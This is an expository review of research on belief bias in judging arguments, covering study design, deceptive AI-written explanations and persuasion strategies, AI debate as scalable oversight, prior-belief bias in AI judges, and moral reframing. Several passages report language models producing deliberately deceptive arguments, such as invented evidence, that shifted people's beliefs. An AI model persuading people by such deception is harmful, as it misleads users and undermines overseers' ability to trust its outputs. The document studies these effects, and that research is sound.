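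Mirrored texts, like the inconsistent arguments of Deans-Browne and Singmann, use nearly the same sentences for both sides. This works for only a few kinds of flaw. Evenly mixed considerations can support either conclusion equally badly, but a valid argument can't be reworked to support the opposite conclusion.

A balanced test measures readers' skill at spotting unsound arguments, but not how often they will be misled outside the experiment. If chatbots produce flawed arguments mostly for conclusions their users like, those users, like the readers in the last row of the first table, will accept nearly as many unsound arguments as sound ones despite their skill.

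Researchers could also test only undecided readers, who have no prior agreement to distort their answers. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) recorded people's views before they read a balanced summary, an emotional argument or a factual one. Neutral people changed their views more than those with entrenched opinions. So a study of undecided readers would probably overestimate how far arguments move everyone else, and it wouldn't show how people with strong moral convictions respond. Undecided people may also be hard to find on topics like abortion. A neutral answer can come from someone who has never considered the question or from someone who has thought about it for years and feels torn, and the two may judge arguments very differently.

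### Measuring agreement and adjusting for it

Researchers who can't balance their arguments can measure agreement and account for it statistically. They should ask about the exact conclusion, since ideology only roughly predicts agreement with it, and ask before the reader sees the argument. Asking first could remind people of their opinions or make them want to stay consistent. To guard against this, researchers can ask in a separate session, as Keller and colleagues did, or ask a random half of participants afterward, as Deans-Browne and Singmann did, and check whether the order changes the ratings.

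The simplest adjustment is to calculate d' separately for conclusions the reader likes and dislikes. For the skilled readers in the worked case, this gives 0.59 and 0.52, whatever the mix of arguments. But individual readers rarely judge enough arguments for this to work. Someone who judges ten sound and ten unsound arguments in the 80/20 mixture sees only two sound arguments with disliked conclusions, so their hit rate for those must be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and z is infinite at 0 and 100.

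A mixed model solves this by analyzing all the answers together. It estimates effects that everyone shares along with differences between individual readers and arguments. If p is the probability that reader i accepts argument j, one version is

z(pᵢⱼ) = β₀ + β₁Sⱼ + β₂Aᵢⱼ + β₃SⱼAᵢⱼ + rᵢ + tⱼ

S is ½ for a sound argument and −½ for an unsound one, and A is ½ if the reader agreed with the conclusion beforehand and −½ if not. With this coding:

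- β₁ is d', averaged over liked and disliked conclusions.
- β₂ is how much lower the reader's bar is for liked conclusions, which is the usual form of belief bias.
- β₃ is how much higher d' is for liked conclusions than for disliked ones.
- r is a reader's general readiness to accept arguments, and t is the appeal of a particular argument.

For the skilled readers, β₁ is 0.56, β₂ is 0.81 and β₃ is 0.06. For the unskilled readers, β₁ and β₃ are 0 and β₂ is 0.78. These values do not depend on the mixture. Researchers can replace the two values of A with a finer scale. They should also let skill vary between readers, because otherwise they will be too confident in their estimate of β₁.

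The term t is easy to forget, but it makes the uncertainty depend on the number of arguments as well as the number of readers. Without it, a study with a thousand readers and only five flawed arguments will produce a result that looks very certain, even if one unusually appealing argument has skewed it.

Adjusting for agreement works only as well as agreement is measured. Suppose that one in five of the unskilled readers' reports of agreement is wrong, because they misread the question or hadn't made up their minds. Among the conclusions they say they agree with, they actually agree with 94 percent of those with sound arguments but only 50 percent of those with unsound ones. They accept 68 percent of the sound arguments in this group and 55 percent of the unsound ones, so 13 of the 18 points of false skill remain after the adjustment. Balancing the arguments avoids this problem because it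 doesn't depend on anyone reporting their opinions accurately.

### When agreement tracks the truth

Adjusting for agreement can also remove real skill from readers' scores. Suppose every sound argument in a test has a true conclusion, every unsound one has a false conclusion, and readers already know the right answer 80 percent of the time. They will agree with the conclusions of 80 percent of the sound arguments and 20 percent of the unsound ones. This is the same mixture as in the first worked case, but here it comes from the readers' knowledge.

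If these readers judge arguments only by whether they believe the conclusion, they will still show an 18-point gap, and adjusting for prior agreement will reduce it to zero. The adjusted result correctly reflects their inability to find flaws in reasoning, but it understates how well they resist being misled by bad arguments, because their knowledge does protect them.

Adjusting for prior agreement can mislead even a researcher who cares only about whether readers find flaws. Suppose a doctor reads that a drug is safe because no trial found side effects. She remembers a trial that did, so she already disbelieved the conclusion and also spots the false premise. If most of her answers are like this, a statistical model can't separate the effect of her skill from that of her prior disagreement, and the researcher may mistake her skill for belief bias.

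Including some unsound arguments for true conclusions helps, because readers can't then succeed just by knowing which conclusions are true. For moral arguments, researchers usually can't say which conclusions are true, so they can't tell how much of readers' prior agreement reflects knowledge. They can report the results with and without adjusting for prior agreement. If the results differ greatly, the estimate of readers' skill depends on how one interprets their prior opinions.

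### Experiments with deliberately flawed arguments

Some studies of fallacious arguments include no sound ones. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) took 200 examples of five kinds of fallacy and used two language models to produce 800 emotionally framed versions. People marked about 87 percent of the 1,000 arguments as fallacious, but a reader who marked every argument that way would have scored 100 percent. Comparing the original and emotional versions can show whether emotional framing makes people flag fewer fallacies. Without sound arguments, it can't show whether people become worse at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones or just more willing to accept any argument.

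*Label Over Logic?* (2026) calculated a "fallacy penalty", which is how much lower people rated the logic of fallacious comments than that of other comments. The penalty was 1.47 points with no label, 1.28 when the label named an AI and 0.42 when it named a human. For comments credited to both a human and an AI, it was 0.49 with one version of the label and 1.29 with the other. If the fallacious comments reached less popular conclusions, all these figures would be too high. But if the same comments appeared under each label, that imbalance couldn't easily explain the differences between labels, which are the paper's main result.

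*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test of validity in AI-written arguments. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each of 28 news headlines, some true and some false. A deceptive explanation argued that a true headline was false or that a false one was true. The researchers checked by hand whether each explanation, if true, would establish its verdict. Then 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could revise their ratings.

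A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Invalid explanations left belief in false headlines 0.35 points lower than valid ones, about as much as adding an explanation had raised it. Validity made no reliable difference for true headlines. Danry and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to reject deceptive explanations that are logically invalid.

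The evidence for this is weaker than it might seem from the number of participants. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines. If they divided evenly, the comparison for false headlines rests on about seven explanations of each kind. The invalid explanations may have happened to be about less believable headlines. The regression also treated all the ratings as independent, although hundreds of people rated the same few texts, so it probably overstated how certain the result was.

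Participants also rated the headline, not the argument, so someone who saw that an explanation was invalid would give the same answer as someone who simply didn't believe the headline. Every deceptive explanation supported the wrong verdict, so readers could resist all of them if they already knew whether the headline was true.

The researchers also found that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. They suggest novelty and emotion as possible reasons, but prior agreement is a simpler one. If participants were usually right already, honest explanations mostly confirmed what they thought. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on the 1-to-5 scale can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers recorded the initial ratings, so they could have checked this, but they left the influence of prior beliefs to future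 studies.

The slider for the second rating started at the participant's first answer, which made it easy to leave the rating unchanged and may have reduced all the effects. Mislabeled items are another risk. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), included a second group that judged trivia, and the paper's table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The explanation labeled deceptive correctly says that black boxes are bright orange, so a reader who knew this would have counted as deceived.

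Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, tested deceptive arguments that either supported or opposed participants' existing views. They identified eight deceptive strategies in arguments by language models, such as inventing evidence, using logical fallacies and misusing authority, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write new arguments that each used one strategy. Another group of participants read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments that the model was told to base on facts alone. Each of the 602 participants rated ten claims, on topics such as lab-grown meat and genetic engineering, before and after reading an argument about each claim. Five of the arguments supported the participant's view and five opposed it.

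Because of this balance, readers' preference for conclusions they already agree with can't explain the differences between strategies. Opposing arguments moved people much more than supporting ones did. Arguments with invented or selective evidence moved people in the intended direction 70 percent of the time when they opposed the reader's view and 35 percent when they supported it. For arguments that kept the claim vague and challenged readers to disprove it, the figures were 57 and 28 percent. Only these two strategies moved opposed readers significantly further than the factual arguments did. Four strategies worked significantly better on opposed readers than on readers who already agreed, but logical fallacies were not among them.

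The study measured changes of opinion, so this result is not the opposite of belief bias. A person who already agrees has little room to agree more, so the difference between opposing and supporting arguments would probably appear even if people judged both kinds equally well. The comparison with the factual arguments is more informative, because opposed readers had similar room to change their minds in every group.

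The researchers asked participants about deception only once, at the end, so the study can't show which arguments they recognized as deceptive. A small follow-up, in which ten people thought aloud, suggests that an argument can persuade people even when they notice a flaw in it. One participant called a statistic "too absurdly high" but found the overall claim plausible without it. Another doubted the figures in an argument for banning sales of gasoline cars but still moved from strong opposition to neutral.

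The treatment of undecided people is a further weakness. Yeo and colleagues chose the ten topics on which the most people had been neutral in earlier research, because settled opinions would make it harder to detect differences between strategies. They assigned undecided participants a side afterward, based on the argument, so the comparison between supporting and opposing arguments includes people who had no view to support or oppose. They also acknowledge that the results may not carry over to highly moralized issues. They tested each strategy with 20 texts, and their model allowed for differences between participants but not between texts.

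Other experiments hold prior agreement constant by always arguing against the participant. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against opinions that 24 people had chosen themselves. The analysis of opinion change left out three of the 96 conversations, which started from a neutral view. In the other 93, people moved toward the chatbot's position 37 times, away from it 12 times and not at all 44 times. One participant found the chatbot's points valid but kept a strong opinion anyway, whereas some people in the previous study doubted the evidence but still changed their opinions. This design can't measure belief bias, because nobody reads an argument for a view they already hold.

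When a study gives people counterarguments to their own views, people with different opinions read different texts. Tamura and colleagues prepared two counterarguments for each dilemma, one for people who had approved of the sacrifice and one for people who had not. If one group had changed its mind more often, that could have been because its members were less sure of their view or because they read a better counterargument.

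In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was from 1 to 9, then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to raise ratings below 5 and lower ratings above 5. Ratings tend to move this way even without a chatbot, because some of the people who gave a very low or very high rating did so partly by chance and will give a more moderate one next time. This is called regression to the mean. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers have to compare its users with people who began with similar ratings and rated the event again without hearing any arguments.

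## Whether AI debate or AI judges remove the bias

A balanced design keeps prior agreement from distorting a study, but it doesn't make readers less biased. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Another is to replace the person with an AI judge, a language model that scores arguments or answers. Both come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

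### Two debaters or one adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half skeptical of the scientific consensus. These judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, discussed each claim with AI over three rounds, and then answered again. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was wrong about half the time. The researchers assigned the sides, so no debater could pick the one the judge already favored. The table shows how often the judges were right in 448 sessions of each kind.

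| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Skeptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Mainstream judges were right 15.2 percentage points more often after a debate than after talking to a single adviser. For skeptical judges the advantage was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added claims about climate change, and debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two topics.

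The 15.2-point gap is between debate and a single AI adviser, and about half of it comes from the single adviser making judges less accurate. Compared with their own first answers, both groups gained about 7 points from debate. Among mainstream judges who started with the right answer, 87 percent kept it after a debate and 64 percent after a single adviser. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 43 percent corrected it after a debate and 42 percent after a single adviser, so more than half stayed wrong either way. Debate mainly protected right answers from a misleading adviser.

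The sessions with one adviser also show how much the judges' first answers mattered. The next table gives the share of these sessions in which the judge ended up agreeing with the adviser.

| Adviser argued for | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's first answer | 90% | 81% |
| The opposite answer | 75% | 51% |

These rates give a d' of about 0.4 when the adviser agreed with the judge and 0.65 when it disagreed. The criterion was about 0.7 standard deviations lower when the adviser agreed. This looks like belief bias, although the judges' first answers were right 61 percent of the time, so sticking with them was partly sensible.

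The two groups also started out about equally accurate. Someone can doubt the official account of COVID-19 and still know that a cloth mask filters less well than a surgical one, so there may have been less bias to remove than the study's recruitment suggests. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, addressed this problem by choosing claims that follow from a broader belief. For example, a person who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also misjudge a claim about US policy toward them in the 1970s. About half of the judges began with the correct broad belief and half with the wrong one, and each read only one debate.

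Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no reliable difference. But the judges were choosing between two statements, so guessing would give 50 percent, and a debate that merely confused people who had started at 41 percent would also have raised their score. The five experiments had 507 participants, about a hundred each, and with a group that size 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. When judges answered a question about a related claim instead of the one debated, their improvement from 50.6 to 58.4 percent could easily have been chance. A weighted vote among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

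### From factual claims to moral ones

All these claims were true or false according to good sources, so the researchers could count correct answers. Nobody can do that for the claim that it is wrong to eat meat from industrial farms. A debate about that claim might change many readers' minds, but a researcher could not tell whether it had made their views more or less accurate.

The debaters' main technique may not carry over to moral arguments either. Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters reference material, and by far their most common technique was to cite conflicting evidence, which they did for about two-thirds of the claims. Such evidence could help readers judge the factual premises of a moral argument, such as how much pain farming causes. It helps less with the premise that eating wrongly produced food is wrong, because no study settles that. A debater would have to appeal to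 the reader's other moral judgments, as in the comparison with chocolate made by forced labor.

Seeing both sides doesn't remove belief bias by itself. The students in Taber and Lodge's study read a balanced set of arguments and still rated those for their own side as stronger. A live debate might reduce the bias more because each debater can attack the other's weakest point, which a reader who likes the conclusion might not look for. The experiments on factual claims are consistent with this but didn't measure how people rated the arguments.

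A debate can also suggest that one side must be right. Elasky and Nakasako had an AI judge assess solutions to programming problems. When both competing solutions were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent of the time without an exchange between opponents. They think that seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections made it seem that one of them had to be right. In a moral debate, too, both arguments can easily be bad. One debater might defend eating meat on the false ground that animals feel no pain, while the other attacks it with the argument that lacks its third premise. The right response is to reject both arguments, but a reader who picks a winner will probably pick the conclusion they already liked.

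### Checking an answer one has already seen

A single adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on. People who consult a chatbot usually expect it to be right, often with reason, and that prior belief can affect how they check its answers.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They first gave a probability for each of two answers. Then they saw GPT-4's answer and revised their probabilities, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also saw a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI and gave a final probability.

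GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. After their research, participants were right 74 percent of the time without the guide and 73 percent with it, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, both right and wrong, but it helped somewhat because the increase was smaller for wrong answers.

Many participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer". This is an argument from ignorance, like the one from the drug trials, but a weak one. Someone with no training in surgery often wouldn't find an existing contradiction in twenty minutes of reading, so finding none should have raised participants' confidence very little. The guide didn't help much. When experts reviewed its questions for the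 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra confidence came from seeing it first. People also have stronger opinions about moral questions than about Lojban grammar and may defer less to an AI on them. But the experiment does weaken the case for telling readers to check AI-written moral arguments themselves. Someone who looks online for support for a moral conclusion will nearly always find some.

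An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a simple form of debate. People who could chat with GPT-3.5 about hard questions were right 69 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who also read one AI-written argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

### AI judges have conclusions they favor

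An AI judge has no political party or eating habits to defend, and it can score thousands of arguments cheaply. But its training makes it much more likely to assert some claims than others. Researchers call these tendencies the model's prior beliefs, and they can affect its scores much as people's beliefs affect theirs.

Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, assembled 27,756 arguments for opposing positions on 1,263 claims. The claims were matters of opinion, common misinformation or harmful statements such as stereotypes. Fifteen models rated how persuasive the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave the bare sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can" a 6, praising its reliance on evidence, though the sentence contained none. Human raters gave both sentences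 a 1.

The bias was strong enough to rank bad arguments above good ones. A one-sentence assertion that matched the model's trained beliefs could score 6 or 7, while a well-made argument for the other side scored 1 or 2. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement. None of them removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and the instruction to set agreement aside made it worse in 35 to 43 percent of conditions. In 88 percent of the failures they analyzed, the model gave the argument a high score even though its written reasoning mentioned the lack of evidence.

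Because bleach really doesn't cure COVID-19, the models' scores could have reflected the truth rather than bias. The researchers therefore trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Dr. Soriel Anvik, an invented person about whom there were no real facts. Its rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are the most extreme cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The results still show that training a model to believe something can change how it scores arguments about it.

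Zahraei and colleagues found the same bias when models graded essays or judged debates. Among well-written essays with the same structure, models scored those with harmful conclusions up to 3.4 points lower, though for one model the gap was only 0.24. A researcher who needs to know whether an argument is well made can't use a score that also reflects disapproval of its conclusion, though a school might want to penalize such an essay.

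The published gaps come mostly from claims that almost everyone accepts or rejects, so they don't show how large the bias would be on contested issues such as eating meat or capital punishment. Many of the models were also small, and the evidence is mixed on whether stronger ones do better. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the smallest gap for harmful claims, at 0.78 points, while the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 had a gap of 2.51. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less prone to other biases, such as favoring longer answers, but not free of them.

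Giving the judge more information doesn't reliably solve the problem. Researchers often give the judge a correct answer to compare with, but in *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that scores became unreliable when that answer conflicted with what the model had learned in training. AI judges that can run their own checks have a similar weakness to Recchia's freelancers. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two such judges confirmed that a database transfer had moved all 200 rows correctly, but one of them had received a false warning from a supposed expert and still gave the work a failing grade.

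AI judges can still be more accurate than people on factual questions. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants' ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same kind of debates. Its accuracy reached as high as 78.5 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without the descriptions. This gap suggests the descriptions didn't reproduce the participants' biases, so the result is weak evidence about how an AI judge with human biases would behave. Debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be chance.

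### Why an AI judge's bias is harder to notice

People disagree when they rate moral or political arguments, so researchers can see that something other than quality may be affecting the ratings. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people compared pairs of arguments about banning single-use plastics. Two people agreed on which argument was better only 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

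Suppose a panel rates two equally good arguments, one for a ban and one against. Half the panel supports the ban, half opposes it, and everyone adds a point to the argument for their own side. The two averages come out equal, and the split in the ratings is easy to see. Suppose an AI judge also favors the ban and adds a point to the argument it agrees with. The argument for the ban then scores a point higher every time the researcher repeats the test. Because the scores look consistent, the researcher may well mistake the extra point for a real difference in quality.

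Checking an AI judge against people may not expose the bias. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched the majority's choice 72 percent of the time, which is encouraging, but a judge that merely shared the majority's opinion of plastic bans would also match it often. A human panel whose members all hold the same view has the same weakness.

Using several AI judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families of models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task close to judging validity. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

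n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, n is about 2.2. The same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on this and two similar sets of problems. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same skill would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimated that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the family of model, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. Neither study measured prior beliefs, but developers train many models on similar text and toward similar views, so their leanings on moral questions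 probably overlap too.

An AI judge is easier to test for bias than a person is. A person who has rated an argument will remember it when rating a version with the opposite conclusion, but a model can rate each version in a fresh session. A researcher can therefore have the model score matched arguments for both sides of every question and check whether the scores always favor one side, though some of the difference may come from one side having better evidence.

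## Moral reframing: arguing from the audience's own values

Readers and AI judges both tend to mark down arguments for conclusions they reject. A writer trying to persuade such readers must keep the conclusion but can choose the premises. Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the moral values of an audience that tends to oppose it. For example, a campaigner might tell conservatives that pollution defiles the country's land rather than that it harms poor people abroad.

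### Five moral foundations

Most research on moral reframing relies on moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. The theory groups the concerns that people treat as moral into five foundations, and researchers use a questionnaire to measure how much a person cares about each. The table gives shortened statements from the version of the questionnaire that Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, 2026) used in an experiment with a chatbot.

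| Foundation | Concern | Statement to agree or disagree with |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Preventing suffering | Compassion is the most crucial virtue |
| Fairness | Justice and equal treatment | Laws should above all treat everyone fairly |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | I am proud of my country's history |
| Authority | Respect for rank and tradition | Children need to learn respect for authority |
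| Purity | Avoiding what is disgusting or degrading | Disgusting acts are wrong even if they harm no one |

Voelkel and Feinberg write in *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* that American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives more strongly endorse loyalty, authority and purity. This compares the two groups with each other, so a typical conservative may still put care above purity.

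### One policy, two sets of values

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed moral reframing. One of their experiments used two short articles that argued for keeping American military spending high. The table summarizes each article as premises and a conclusion.

| | From loyalty and authority | From fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A country should be united and strong | Everyone should have a fair chance in life |
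| Connecting claim | The military unites Americans and keeps their nation the greatest in the world | In the military, disadvantaged people can overcome poverty and gain equal standing |
| Conclusion | Military spending should stay high | Military spending should stay high |

To write the argument from fairness, a writer starts with the conclusion, identifies values that liberal readers hold but the usual arguments ignore, and looks for a claim that connects the policy to one of them. Finding that claim is the hard part. Even a reader who accepts it could reply that college grants would help poor people more than tanks would.

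Belief bias works against a reframed argument because the audience finds its conclusion unwelcome, even though they welcome at least one of its premises. How far the argument should move a careful reader depends on how probable the reader finds its premises, since these probabilities set a minimum for the conclusion of a valid argument. Suppose the loyalty and fairness arguments each include any further premise they need to be valid, and a liberal reader is sure of that premise. If she gives the value in the loyalty argument a probability of 30 percent and its connecting claim 90 percent, the premises have at least a 20 percent chance of all being true, so she should give the conclusion at least 20 percent. If she gives the value in the fairness argument 95 percent and its connecting claim 60 percent, the minimum is 55 percent.

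Used this way, reframing can be good reasoning. Someone seeking reflective equilibrium should want to know that their own values support a policy they oppose. But the writer picks premises because the reader will accept them, and those premises may be neither true nor important. In another of Feinberg and Willer's experiments, participants read an article that supported universal health care on the grounds that leaving people uninsured means more unclean, infected and diseased Americans. A supporter of universal health care could use that argument even if they found it repellent.

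Feinberg and Willer also suggested that readers may scrutinize arguments from their own values less closely, because moral judgments come largely from quick feelings. If so, readers are lenient about premises they already agree with, much as they are about conclusions they already agree with. The experiments did not test this.

### The first experiments

Few people reframe without prompting. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance at a $50 bonus if they succeeded. About 74 percent of the arguments appealed to liberal values and 9 percent to conservative ones, while 34 percent attacked a conservative value, for example by telling religious readers that their faith should play no part in the law. When 84 conservatives wrote to liberals in favor of making English the official language, 70 percent appealed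 to conservative values and 8 percent to liberal ones. People were better at recognizing reframed arguments than writing them. In a follow-up, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives picked the reframed article as the one more likely to persuade the other side.

In four more experiments, Feinberg and Willer randomly assigned people to read different articles, then measured their support for the policy on a five-point scale. The table shows how much more support the reframed article produced among readers on the side that usually opposes it.

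| Policy and readers | Reframed article | Comparison article | Difference in support | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, conservatives | Purity | Fairness | 0.38 | 0.03 to 0.72 |
| Military spending, liberals | Fairness | Loyalty and authority | 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.86 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | Fairness | 0.58 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| Same-sex marriage, conservatives | Loyalty | History of skiing | 0.52 | 0.02 to 1.02 |
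| Official English, liberals | Fairness | History of neckties | 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.77 |

Without the neutral articles on skiing and neckties, a reframed article could look persuasive only because the usual one had annoyed people. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage about as much after reading the usual fairness article as after reading the skiing article, so the loyalty article probably did raise their support.

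The margins of error are wide, though, and the "conservatives" in these experiments were not very conservative. The samples leaned liberal, and the estimates for conservatives are for a person one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. In the health care experiment, that person would score about 4.7 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is strongly conservative. The experiments also used only one article per policy for each set of values, so the articles may have differed in quality as well as in values.

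Ten weeks before the 2016 presidential election, Voelkel and Feinberg tested moral reframing by showing 397 Americans one of two messages against Donald Trump. The loyalty message claimed that he "has repeatedly behaved disloyally towards our country" and had dodged the draft during the Vietnam War. The fairness message accused him of discriminating against Muslims. Conservatives rated their likelihood of voting for him at 75 out of 100 after the fairness message and 56 after the loyalty message, while moderates and liberals responded similarly to both. In a second study, liberals supported Hillary Clinton less after a fairness message about her paid speeches to Wall Street banks than after a loyalty message.

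Only 85 of the people who read about Trump were conservatives, so the 19-point difference could plausibly be as small as 6 points or as large as 32. Nobody read a neutral message, so part of the difference may have come from conservatives rallying to Trump after the fairness message. The messages also contained different facts, and conservatives may have found the draft story more damaging or less familiar than the charge of discrimination, regardless of their moral foundations.

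### Larger and stricter tests

Researchers have tested reframing most often on environmental issues, where American conservatives tend to support action less than liberals do. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, reported that messages built on loyalty, authority and purity narrowed that gap. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026) reported a preregistered replication in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*. In both of their studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the gap in attitudes or stated intentions.

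*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (2026), by Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, including Feinberg and Willer, was a much larger test. It compared the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages in one experiment with 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between parties, although a message that works by matching conservative values should work better on conservatives.

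The reframed message, about protecting the purity of American land, was still among the more effective ones, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the research, *A registered report megastudy*. It seems to have persuaded people in general, which is useful to a campaigner but is poor evidence for the theory behind it.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result for reframing. It tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans. One message described the country's natural wonders as sacred and pristine, warned that climate change was tainting them, and asked people to write about whether they should be kept pure. It raised financial advocacy, which combined a donation with a commitment to move money out of banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points overall and 7 points among Republicans,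 the largest gain of any intervention in both cases. It also raised actual donations by 7 percent of the maximum, unlike any message in Voelkel and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people had to write as well as read. But the experiment can't show that the match with conservative values caused the effect, because Republicans gained about as much as the whole sample and the closest comparison message differed in more than its values. That message called climate change unfair to the most vulnerable and asked people to write about whether acting on it would make the world more just. It did less for financial advocacy, but it also relied on frightening predictions.

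One reason for the mixed results may be that persuaders guess wrongly about what their audience values. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 3,455 people and found that care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for climate policies across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

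Even when groups differ in their values, the difference can be a poor guide to what any one reader values. Suppose, hypothetically, that a message raises support by 2 points among people whose top value it matches and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. If 30 in 100 conservatives put purity first, sending all of them the purity message would lower their average support by 0.8 points. Asking each person what they value and writing accordingly would raise it by 2 points.

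*Framing Morality*, a systematic review of 57 randomized experiments, also found that moral appeals worked best when they fitted the audience's ideology. But nonmoral appeals were often at least as persuasive, especially on issues that people did not see as moral, and some moral appeals backfired with audiences who knew little about the issue or resisted the position. *The Argument and Some Objections*, a set of course notes on moral psychology, raises the question of why reframing seems to work at all if the evidence that groups differ in their moral psychology is weak. A reframed message may persuade people by giving them a reason they haven't heard before, one that would have moved them whatever their moral foundations. Feinberg and Willer found some evidence against this in their military experiment. Liberals did find the fairness article more novel, but when the analysis included both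 novelty and the belief that the military promotes fairness, only the belief still helped to explain their greater support.

### Persuaded and less willing to compromise

Moral arguments can change people's views and also lead them to see those views as moral matters. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested this in the three experiments of *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 Americans. Participants read a message against either crime surveillance software or hiring algorithms. The moral messages stressed harm, lost liberty or unfairness, and the nonmoral ones stressed cost and inefficiency. A control group read only a neutral description.

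Both kinds of message persuaded people. The moral messages also strengthened people's moral conviction about the technology, while the nonmoral ones weakened it. The third experiment measured willingness to compromise, partly with a game in which compromising affected participants' earnings. People who had read the moral message compromised less. Exploratory analyses suggested that anger and disgust drove the increase in conviction.

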